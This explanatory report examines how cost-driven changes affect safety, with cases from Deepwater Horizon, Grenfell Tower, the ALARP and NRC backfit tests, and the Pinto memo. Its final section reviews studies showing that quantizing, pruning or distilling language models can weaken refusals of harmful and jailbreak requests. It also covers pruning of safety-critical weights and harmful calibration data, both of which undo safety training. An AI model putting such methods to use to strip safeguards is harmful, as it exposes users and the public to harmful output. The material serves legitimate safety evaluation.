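| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | Yes | On shore |
| Not waiting for cement test results, or redesigning the cement | Yes | On shore |
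| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | On shore |
| Pumping leftover materials into the well, which avoided disposal problems | Yes | On shore |
| Removing mud from the pipe to the rig before setting an upper cement plug | Unclear | On shore |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Unclear | On shore |
| Not installing additional barriers | Yes | On shore |
| Not investigating a troubling pressure test further | Yes | On the rig |
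| Bypassing tanks that helped the crew monitor the well, and doing other jobs at the same time | Yes | On the rig |

Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing lies to one side, cement may not push the mud out of the narrow gap on that side, and gas can rise through the mud that remains. According to the commission, BP's original designs called for at least 16 centralizers. But the *Chief Counsel's Report*, a longer account by the commission's lawyers, says the January 2010 plan called for at least 11. BP did not begin ordering them until 31 March. Its supplier had six of the preferred type in stock and normally wanted four to six weeks' notice.

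On 15 April Halliburton's computer model indicated that six centralizers were too few. With a senior manager's permission, a BP engineering manager had 15 more flown to the rig. The next day the team's leader, John Guide, objected that they were the wrong type, with separate parts that could come loose in the well, and that they would take ten hours to install. BP used only the original six.

BP's decision to use six centralizers got no formal review. The lawyers found that BP had not asked Halliburton to model the well with six, and had not consulted its own cement expert or the supplier's technician, who was already on the rig. Halliburton's engineer heard about the decision second-hand and emailed BP to ask whether he should run the model again. Nobody answered. He ran it anyway, but some of the figures he had from BP were out of date, so his prediction of trouble was unreliable. The lawyers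 could not establish whether using six centralizers contributed to the blowout, only that it raised the risk of a bad cement job.

A cement evaluation log uses sound to find gaps in the cement around a well's casing. BP had technicians waiting on the rig to run one, at a cost of about $128,000. BP's engineers had drawn up a decision tree that based the choice on whether any fluid had leaked into the rock during cementing. None had, so BP sent the technicians home on the morning of 20 April, which probably saved eight hours of rig time. The absence of leaks showed that the cement had not escaped into the rock, but it showed very little about whether the cement had sealed the well.

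The lawyers acknowledge that most operators would not have run the log at that stage. They think BP should have, because its plan for removing the mud left the cement at the bottom as the only barrier against a blowout. The log might not have prevented the accident, because the lawyers believe the oil and gas probably came up through the end of the casing, where a log cannot test the cement. But it might have found faults in the cement around the casing. That cement would have stopped the flow if it had set properly.

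BP had a management-of-change process for well design but did not usually apply it to drilling procedures in the final days and weeks, so neither decision went through it. The plan for leaving the well changed repeatedly in its last week, apparently without formal review. The government's review was also weak. Federal rules required the upper plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed unless an alternative was at least as safe. An official of the Minerals Management Service, the regulator at the time, approved BP's much deeper plug in less than 90 minutes. The commission could not tell what, if anything, he had done to compare the two depths.

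In BP's case, the commission says it cannot tell whether anyone consciously chose a riskier option because it cost less. Mother Jones reports that the commission's chief counsel saw no evidence that people on the rig had intentionally cut corners, but seven of the nine decisions were made on shore. In his objection, Guide gave both a safety reason and a time reason for the same choice, which shows how hard it is to separate motives.

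The commission therefore focused on what BP could prove. It accepted cheaper or quicker methods that are "proven to be equally safe", and it wanted companies to require rigorous analysis as proof. Unlike OSHA's rule, this requirement singles out cost savings. But if BP had applied it only to decisions that staff described as savings, Guide could have avoided the analysis by saying that his decision was about loose parts.

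Since November 2011, federal rules have required offshore operators to have written management-of-change procedures for equipment, operating procedures, materials and personnel, including contractors. The rules exempt replacements in kind.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. During a refurbishment that finished in 2016, contractors covered it with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people.

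The architects originally specified zinc panels. The landlord, the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), wanted to cut the cost, and its main contractor, Rydon, offered cheaper aluminium composite panels. The construction industry calls this "value engineering". The amount often quoted, £293,368, is the saving Rydon reported to the TMO for "cassette" panels, which are folded into shallow trays and hung on rails. Inside Housing's *We will be quids in* reports that Rydon's cladding subcontractor, Harley, had estimated the real saving at £419,627. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap* records that a Rydon manager later told the inquiry the firm had probably kept some of the difference as profit.

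Rydon also quoted a price for flat panels riveted to the building, which would have saved the TMO £376,175, about £83,000 more than the cassettes. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 10* reports that the flat panels also performed much better in fire tests. The TMO switched from zinc to save money, but it and the council's planning officers chose the cassettes, the more dangerous form of panel, for their appearance. A review of only the cheapest options would have missed that choice.

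The council had two chances to review the cladding. Its planning officers approved the appearance, which did not involve a fire assessment. Its building control department was supposed to check the work against the building regulations, and it issued a completion certificate in July 2016.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the decision to use these panels in cassette form was primarily responsible for the spread of the fire. It concluded that the architects, Studio E, bore a very significant degree of responsibility and had not recognised that the panels were dangerous. The fire engineers, Exova, never completed the fire safety strategy for the refurbished building, and the design team went ahead without it. The inquiry also severely criticised Rydon, among other firms, according to Construction Management's *Grenfell Inquiry*.

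The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers of cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were in cassette form. Better information from Arconic might have alerted the designers. The council's building control department also failed in its legal duty to ensure the design complied with the regulations. It did not ask for information it needed, and its overworked officer did not examine the cladding properly.

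### England's gateways

The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator for England and a stricter process for higher-risk buildings, which are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A project has to pass three "gateways". At the first, the planning authority considers fire safety before granting permission. At the second, in force since October 2023, the regulator must approve the detailed design before construction begins. At the third, the regulator inspects the finished work and decides whether people can move in.

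Once the design is approved, the builder must record each change to it, and the reason, before carrying it out. For a "notifiable" change, the builder must also tell the regulator in advance. For a "major" change, such as a different number of storeys or staircases, it must wait for the regulator's approval, which should take up to six weeks. Replacing a product with one that has the same or a better fire classification is generally notifiable, while a worse classification makes the change major.

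Under this system, Rydon could not have made the switch after construction began without involving the regulator. But the TMO agreed to the aluminium panels before then, so they would have been part of the original design. The main protection would have been the second gateway, where the team would have had to explain how the whole wall met the fire regulations.

The regulator has struggled to keep up with applications. It is supposed to decide on the design of a new building within 12 weeks and on work to an existing one within eight. During 2025, decisions on new buildings typically took about 36 weeks. The regulator said around 70 percent of applications did not meet the requirements, and blamed developers for failing to show how their designs complied. Developers complained of unclear guidance, inconsistent reviewers and little chance to correct small mistakes without starting again.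 They also said the delays were holding up thousands of homes.

A high refusal rate suggests that many firms were not used to proving their designs safe, but it does not show how many designs were dangerous, because an incomplete application can describe a safe building. A House of Lords committee criticised the delays in December 2025 and called for a simpler route for small jobs such as replacing bathrooms. By then the government had brought in new leaders and more staff, and a new unit was handling applications for new buildings faster. In January 2026 the regulator moved from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate public body.

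The most awkward delays were in removing dangerous cladding from existing towers, because this work also has to pass the second gateway. Residents waited longer in unsafe buildings while the regulator checked the repairs. Quick approval could have allowed replacement walls that were also dangerous, but scrutinizing safety improvements as closely as other work can prolong a hazard.

### Equivalent in what respect?

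All of these systems need a baseline to compare a change with. For a chemical plant, it is the design specification and safety information; for a well, the approved plan; and for an English tower, the design that passed the second gateway. Aviation's changed product rule uses an earlier model of the aircraft. All of the systems also require someone to ask questions about a change before making it, but they differ most in who decides whether the change can go ahead. OSHA lets the company decide, while England's regulator has to approve major changes. In the offshore industry in 2010, a company needed the government's permission for some changes but could make others without anyone's permission.

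Outside approval offers more protection against a company in a hurry, but only if the outsider has time and expertise as well as the power to refuse. The official who dealt with BP's cement plug and the council officer at Grenfell both had that power.

Neither kind of approval helps much when people compare the wrong property, because they could then honestly call a dangerous substitute equivalent. Nypro's engineers checked that their pipe matched the reactor in flow and pressure, but not that its supports could take the sideways forces. Amoco's new drum matched the old one in every respect, including the dangerous stack. Planners at Grenfell looked at the colour and shape of the panels.

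England's use of fire classifications is an improvement because it is based on the property that matters, but it still depends on testing the product the right way. Arconic's panels performed very differently when riveted flat than when hung as cassettes. A builder comparing two products by their certified class also has to check that the manufacturer tested them in the form that will go on the wall.

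## How is a saving weighed against added risk?

A cheaper design is often a little less safe, and someone has to decide whether the saving justifies the extra risk. British law favours safety by requiring employers to pay for a protection unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. US nuclear regulators have to justify the cost of most new requirements for existing plants. Both approaches usually involve estimating how likely an accident is, and a large error in that estimate can reverse the decision.

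### From a coal mine to ALARP

In 1949 the Court of Appeal in London heard a claim over the death of a miner named Edwards, who was working underground when the side of a road gave way. The National Coal Board could avoid liability if securing the road had not been "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said in *Edwards v National Coal Board* that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave out a measure only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

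Parliament used similar words in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers every employer in Britain. Engineers call the test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". With numbers, it becomes a rule to adopt a safety measure unless

C / B > F

where C is the measure's cost, B is the money value of the harm it should prevent, and F is a factor greater than 1. In plain cost-benefit analysis, F equals 1.

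If a measure also saves the company money, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, subtracts the saving from C, according to its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. To calculate B, analysts need a value for preventing a death, which they usually base on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. That is about the 2018 British figure that Goodfellow (2025) gives pipeline operators in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*.

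Suppose a new valve costs £6 million, saves £1 million in repairs and should prevent half a death over its life. Its net cost is £5 million and its safety benefit is £1 million, so C / B is 5. Whether the company must fit the valve depends on F, and no court has set a value for F. A former head of HSE proposed values at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the current guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). He suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. Regulators still cite these numbers, though the Office of Rail Regulation removed such multipliers from its guidance in 2008, according to its *Internal Guidance on Cost Benefit Analysis* (2008).

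ONR treats the test as mainly a matter of reasoned argument, which a calculation can support but not replace. It expects companies to follow established good practice or show that an alternative is at least as good, and it doesn't accept a calculation as justification for anything worse. ONR also doesn't consider whether a particular company can afford a measure.

ONR wants designers to start from the safest option and justify any step down from it. A cost-driven choice is then a decision to do without a protection, and the money saved is C. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, ruled out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Taken literally, that would leave no room for weighing costs. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, applies the same test but is more careful on this point. Its *Meaning of duty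 to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) lets a company choose the cheaper option if the safer one's extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the extra protection.

### Why regulators reject "reverse ALARP"

Suppose the fire-suppression system on an oil platform breaks five years before the platform is due to close. Repairs would cost £3 million and would prevent little expected harm in the time left. The owner argues that the cost is grossly disproportionate and leaves the system broken.

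This is "reverse ALARP", and Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), which the industry wrote to match HSE's approach, rejects it. It argues that operators must always meet good practice, and that repairing the system must be good practice because someone once thought it worth installing. An operator may remove a protection if the original reason for it has gone, for example because the hazard no longer exists. HSE's withdrawn circular likewise treated relaxing a control as exceptional, and gave the example of new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought.

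The industry's reasoning is flawed because a company that once did more than the law required would have to keep doing it, which could discourage companies from exceeding the minimum. The Australian regulator avoids this problem by allowing a company to remove a control that was never necessary. It may also accept a removal if the control has become much more expensive to maintain, if other controls now provide most of its protection, or if it interferes with another control. The company must first assess the risk thoroughly. The regulator does not accept removing a control to cut operating costs if nobody has considered whether keeping it is reasonably practicable.

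Reviewers should also be cautious when a company proposes to save money by dropping a protection it has already bought, because only the upkeep still counts as a cost. An alarm system that was worth £1 million to install should easily be worth £20,000 a year to maintain, unless the hazard has shrunk. If the owner now calculates otherwise, a reviewer should ask which estimates have changed.

That argument doesn't settle the case of the broken fire system, because repairing it would be a new expense for the owner. But without the ban, an owner could neglect a protection until repairs became too expensive to justify. ONR is more flexible about improvements that a plant has never had. It may accept that an improvement is not worth making if the plant's closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years.

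### Changes to the British test in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended dropping the gross disproportion test. Companies would instead do what is "proportionate" to the risk. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, links the recommendation to a 2011 judgment that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law.

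The UK government responded by proposing to define the term instead. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, promised legislation explaining what "grossly disproportionate" means for nuclear employers. The government planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of 2026. The paper describes the existing test backwards, as requiring a measure unless the *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to the cost. A definition could leave the test almost unchanged or bring F close to 1, depending on the wording.

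ONR's draft principles of July 2026, described in a consultation paper (ONR, 2026), would also raise the radiation dose below which inspectors do not normally press companies for further reductions. The level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for a member of the public near a nuclear site during normal operation. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. Companies would still have a legal duty to reduce doses below the new level where reasonably practicable. ONR aimed to publish the final principles by the end of 2026.

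Ministers argue that excessive caution makes nuclear power slow and expensive without making it safer. The policy brief *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, counters that their reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down safety risks.

### The US backfit rule

A "backfit" is a change the NRC imposes on an existing plant through a new requirement or a new reading of an old one. The 1988 version of the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase the protection of the public and that this increase justifies the cost. The NRC does not have to justify the cost of making a plant comply with existing rules, or of measures needed for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety the law demands.

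The NRC therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas in Britain the company has to show that an improvement costs too much. The US rule also makes small losses of safety hard to reverse. An owner can add a minimal amount of risk under 10 CFR 50.59 without the NRC's approval, but the NRC generally can't order a change that would remove only a minimal amount, because the rule requires a substantial improvement.

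To compare costs with benefits, the NRC puts a price on radiation dose. The unit is the person-rem, which is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. In 2022 the agency raised its value from $2,000 to $5,200 by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the estimated chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer or comparable harm:

$9.0 million × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200

Suppose a new pump would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000 for 20 years, and the accident would expose the population to 1 million person-rem. The pump would prevent an expected 200 person-rem of exposure, worth about $1 million. Analysts would add the evacuation, clean-up and other losses the pump might prevent, and discount benefits in later years.

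After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of about 30 US reactors. The filters would have cost roughly $15 million per reactor, more than the benefits the staff could quantify, but the staff still favored them, partly because the accident estimates were so uncertain. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013 but did not require filters, and in 2015 they stopped work on a rule that might have required them.

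The 2025 executive order behind the NRC's rewrite of its regulations affects both parts of this method. It directed the agency to set strict thresholds for when it can require design changes to a reactor already under construction. It also directed the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, under which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. The $5,200 value depends on that model. If the NRC stopped counting very small doses, the calculated benefit of preventing an accident that exposes millions of people to them would fall, and fewer backfits would pass.

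### A worked example

A company is designing a chemical plant and could save £500,000 a year by leaving out a second cooling system. (All the numbers are invented.) Its engineers estimate that this would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a severe accident. The accident would do £10 billion of harm, counting deaths, injuries, evacuation and clean-up. The expected harm is

0.00001 × £10 billion = £100,000 a year

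Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the company should leave the system out, because it would save £500,000 at an expected cost of £100,000.

Under gross disproportion, C / B is 500,000 / 100,000, or 5. If the neighbours otherwise face very little risk, a regulator might use a factor of 2, and the company could still leave the system out. If they already face a risk near the limit of what regulators tolerate, the factor might be 10, and the company would have to install it.

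Now suppose the engineers' probability could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

| Actual added chance per year | Expected harm per year | C / B | Plain cost-benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | £1,000 | 500 | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| 1 in 100,000 | £100,000 | 5 | Leave out | Leave out | Install |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 million | 0.05 | Install | Install | Install |

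The possible errors don't cancel out. If the true chance is 100 times lower than the estimate, the expected harm falls by only £99,000 a year, but if it is 100 times higher, the harm rises by £9.9 million. Say the engineers are 95 percent sure of their estimate and think there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is 100 times higher. The expected harm is then

0.95 × £100,000 + 0.05 × £10 million = £595,000 a year

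which is more than the saving. Even under plain cost-benefit analysis, the company should now install the system.

Errors this large occur. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions. HSE's withdrawn circular put the uncertainty in accident frequencies at a factor of ten or more.

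A disproportion factor of 10 gives some protection against these errors, because a company can reject a measure only if its cost is more than ten times the estimated benefit. It doesn't protect against a hundredfold error, so British guidance adds other precautions. HSE expects companies to vary their main assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when using the calculation to reject a measure. Oil & Gas UK recommends cautious assumptions when the consequences could be severe, so that uncertainty is unlikely to lead to a less safe choice.

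### What the Ford Pinto memo was about

The best-known calculation of this kind is a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby. They estimated the cost of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over:

12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

They then estimated the benefit:

- 180 deaths × $200,000 = $36.0 million
- 180 serious burns × $67,000 = $12.1 million
- 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $1.5 million

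The total was about $49.5 million, so the cost was 2.8 times the benefit.

Ford sent the memo to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a rollover standard. The memo dealt with rollovers and covered a year's US sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer. Its $200,000 figure for a death was based on the agency's own. In 1977 Mark Dowie's article "Pinto Madness", in the magazine Mother Jones, presented the memo as part of Ford's reason for not fixing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind, a type of crash the memo did not address. Many later accounts described the memo as Ford's decision to let Pinto owners burn. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected the story and noted that the judge in the most famous Pinto trial had kept the memo from the jury.

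Correcting the story doesn't clear Ford. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld the verdict against the company in that trial. It found evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour, and that managers had left them out to save money.

The memo's conclusion was also sensitive to its assumptions. The benefits would have equaled the costs at a value of about $700,000 per death. The $9 million that the NRC used in its 2022 calculation is worth roughly $1.7 million in 1973 money, so a modern analyst using the same casualty estimates would have recommended the rollover standard. A British regulator applying a factor of 3 to the original numbers would have recommended it too.

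### Whose money and whose risk

A company receives a saving every year, while the harm may never happen and would fall largely on other people. If the invented chemical plant's owner has only £1 billion to lose, it can't pay for a £10 billion accident. Its own expected loss is £10,000 a year, so the saving is 50 times the owner's expected loss but only 5 times the total expected loss. Cost-benefit analysis counts everyone's losses equally, but a project can pass because the owner gains more than the neighbours lose, even if nobody compensates them.

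When operators make several small changes to a plant, each saving has to be weighed against the plant as it stands after the earlier changes. If the harms only add, ten changes that each save more than the harm they cause are also worth making together, although the total risk may become intolerable for the people nearby. But harms often multiply, as in the example of the apartment block's boiler. Suppose a plant's main cooling fails once in ten years, and each of its two backups fails to start one time in 100. All three fail together about once in 100,000 years. Without one backup, the plant loses all cooling about once in 1,000 years, and without either, once in ten. An analyst who compared each removal with the original plant would estimate that each adds about 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of losing all cooling, but the second removal would add nearly 1 in 10.

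Economists reply that spending too much on one risk also causes deaths. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, a company might have to spend £20 million to prevent one death when the same money could prevent ten elsewhere. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham studied 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could have saved about twice as many lives. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman objected that many of the expensive environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so there was less wasted money to redirect than the study implied.

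Safety measures can also do harm by raising prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that when Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, higher electricity prices led people to use less heating, which caused more deaths than the accident itself. This supports the British government's argument that delay does harm, although shutting down every reactor is a much bigger step than requiring another safety feature.

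The Australian rail regulator requires each risk to be as low as reasonably practicable and rejects moving money to wherever it saves the most lives. An operator therefore can't neglect passengers on one line because those on another face greater danger. This rule probably leads to some additional deaths overall, but it prevents an operator from leaving a small group unprotected because protecting them is expensive.

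The economists' argument is strongest for a health service or a transport department, which can move money from one life-saving programme to another. It is weaker for a company's cost-driven choice. The owner of the chemical plant could use its £500,000 a year to lower prices, pay dividends or improve safety elsewhere, so a reviewer should find out how the money would be used before counting it as saving lives.

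## Which ways of cutting an AI model's running cost can alter its safety?

Every common way of making a language model cheaper to run can change how safely it behaves, although the change is often small and sometimes an improvement. In most studies, storing a model's numbers at half the usual precision does little harm. At a quarter of the usual precision, some small models have become much more likely to answer harmful requests, while their scores on ordinary quality tests stayed level. Shortening a model's reasoning usually leaves overseers with less to read. Most of these measurements come from open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, which outside researchers can download and compress. The results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies run.

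### How quantization saves memory

Developers usually store each of a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs more cheaply. A model with 8 billion weights needs

- at 16 bits: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes
- at 4 bits: 8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

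Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software therefore splits the weights into small groups and picks 16 values for each group, often evenly spaced. If the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the gap between neighbouring values is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, an error of 0.013. With 8 bits there are 256 values and the gap is about 0.003, so the same weight becomes 0.138.

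The software must also store the spacing and starting point of each group. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested a common format that uses 32 bits for this per 64 weights. That adds half a bit per weight, so the 4-bit model in the example would take up 4.5 gigabytes.

A model that takes up less space can run on a cheaper machine, and it often generates text faster because the processor spends less time fetching weights from memory. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it can run on a single workstation graphics card, as Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantized but Deceptive?*.

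Each rounding error from quantization is tiny, but every token depends on billions of them. Refusals may be especially sensitive to these errors because whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply, and a small change there can alter the rest. Most quantization methods try to keep the model's general output close to the original, but they don't specifically preserve refusals.

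### Refusals can fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the model's text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to guide the rounding of weights. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a Llama model with 1 billion weights fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

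A company that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine models. Like the bypass pipe at Flixborough, they matched the originals on the properties someone had checked. The quality scores were fairly weak, though, because two of the three compared an answer's wording with a reference text. A harder test of ability might have revealed problems in some of the models.

The change in refusal rate also depended heavily on the format. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on personal computers, changed the rate by less than 3 percentage points in all six models.

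Quantization can also weaken a model's safety on medical requests while barely changing its exam score. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.9 percent on US medical licensing questions, down from 59.6 percent before quantization, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell by 17.8 percent. Its score on emergency cases in another test fell by 27 percent, though there were only 19 such cases. Some of the study's other accuracy results are hard to interpret because, even before quantization, two of the models scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on a second exam with four options per question.

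### Small changes, and changes in the other direction

Compressing a language model to 4 bits can leave it almost as safe as the original, according to human raters. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 risky questions. The linguists judged 7.4 percent of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8 percent after 4-bit compression with a method called QUIK. With a different method at 2 bits, 13.5 percent were unsafe and many more answers were gibberish.

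QUIK did much worse on another model, Mistral 7B. An AI judge rated 85 percent of that model's answers safe before compression, 76 percent after QUIK and 83 percent after AWQ. For Llama, AWQ was less safe than QUIK. A company therefore can't choose a safe method from results for a different model.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies in two tests. The first test supplied the opening eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, the original Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 18.0 percent of the time and its 4-bit copy 24.2 percent. (Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase, with a wide margin of error.)

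The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have had these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding errors had effects in both directions, which averaged close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of every rounding error, the estimated effect also reversed, and larger errors had proportionally larger effects. The direction of each change therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and nothing Kaya measured could predict that direction.

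Engineers often check a compressed model by measuring how well it still predicts ordinary text. When the compression errors were half their real size, Llama's predictions barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. This change made the model more cautious, but the same check could presumably miss a change that made it more dangerous.

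### Truthfulness, bias and 8-bit copies

Fu and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization had little effect on truthfulness in most tests. Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged simple statements, such as which country a city is in, 97.2 percent of the time at 16 bits and 95.1 or 96.8 percent at 4 bits, depending on the method. But Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent when it was quantized with the AWQ method. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama 2 13B gave truthful answers 67.8 percent of the time before quantization and about 64.5 percent after. Changing how the model chose each token recovered part of that loss without retraining.

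The results for bias are mixed. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 13 benchmarks. Compressed models produced less toxic language but slightly more stereotyping and unfair treatment. On ambiguous questions that tempt a model to assume a stereotype, 4-bit AWQ compression raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias score from 3.8 to 7.0 out of 100 but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 2.2 to 1.6.

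Most studies find little cause for concern at 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in its overall rate of refusal or compliance, and Twagirayezu and Mitra measured losses of at most 1.9 percent on multiple-choice medical tests. But Marcuzzi and colleagues found that Llama's bias score rose to between 5.3 and 5.9 at 8 bits.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports far more harm. Before compression, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 percent of harmful instructions. After compression by three methods that also train the model on sample conversations, it complied with 15 to 42 percent at 8 bits and 17 to 42 percent at 4 bits. The small difference between 8 and 4 bits suggests that the extra training did much of the damage, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The training was probably not the only cause, because AWQ, which involves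 no such training, raised compliance at 8 bits from 25 to 39 percent under one sampling setting known to weaken refusals.

The choice of sample conversations also mattered. When the researchers replaced ten benign examples with ten harmful ones, all three methods produced 4-bit copies that complied more than 70 percent of the time. Someone who downloads a compressed model would need to know what data went into it as well as how many bits it uses.

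### Repairing a compressed model

Developers can recover much of the lost safety. In the Q-resafe method, the original model and its compressed copy answer the same prompts. Further training then teaches the copy to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. This reduced the share of harmful instructions that a 4-bit copy complied with from 42 percent to 2.4 percent, and hardly changed the copy's general usefulness. The process took about 1.2 hours of graphics processor time.

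Other methods protect safety during compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the quantization process that penalises the loss of safety training. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety that a model lost in earlier fine-tuning. This takes less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights.

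Such a repair costs very little compared with the savings from running a smaller model for months, so a company would struggle to justify leaving it out under a test like ALARP. But someone first has to test the compressed copy for safety and find that it needs repair.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, either one at a time or in whole blocks such as neurons and layers. Removing scattered weights saves less than it might appear, because the software has to record which ones remain. Some graphics processors handle a regular pattern in which two of every four weights survive. If each survivor takes 16 bits plus 2 bits for its position, the average is

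(2 × 16 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 9 bits per original weight

instead of 16.

Pruning tends to damage a model more than moderate quantization does. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that a 4-bit model kept most of the original's trustworthiness, a measure that includes toxicity, fairness and privacy, while pruning half the weights significantly reduced trustworthiness. However, according to Marcuzzi and colleagues' review of earlier research, removing whole blocks tended to reduce bias.

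Pruning poses a particular risk to a model's refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) identified about 3 percent of a model's weights that were important for safety but not for general usefulness. Removing them undid most of the model's safety training and left its other abilities largely intact. The researchers chose those weights deliberately, but a pruning method that keeps only what a model needs for ordinary tasks could remove some of them by accident.

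### Distillation into a smaller model

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". A conventional model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so replacing a teacher of 70 billion weights with a student of 8 billion cuts the computation per token by almost 90 percent.

The student learns only as much safe behaviour as its training conveys. If the teacher's examples are all solved mathematics problems, the student has few refusals to imitate. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models with 3 to 235 billion weights, concludes that distillation and other training after the initial stage may systematically weaken safety. This conclusion is tentative because models from different developers differ in many other ways.

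In older experiments on much smaller language models, however, distillation reduced toxicity and bias, though in one case it also made the model less effective. Two of the four models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested were distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. These two were generally less toxic and less prone to stereotypes than comparable models that did not reason. The researchers credit the reasoning, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of distillation.

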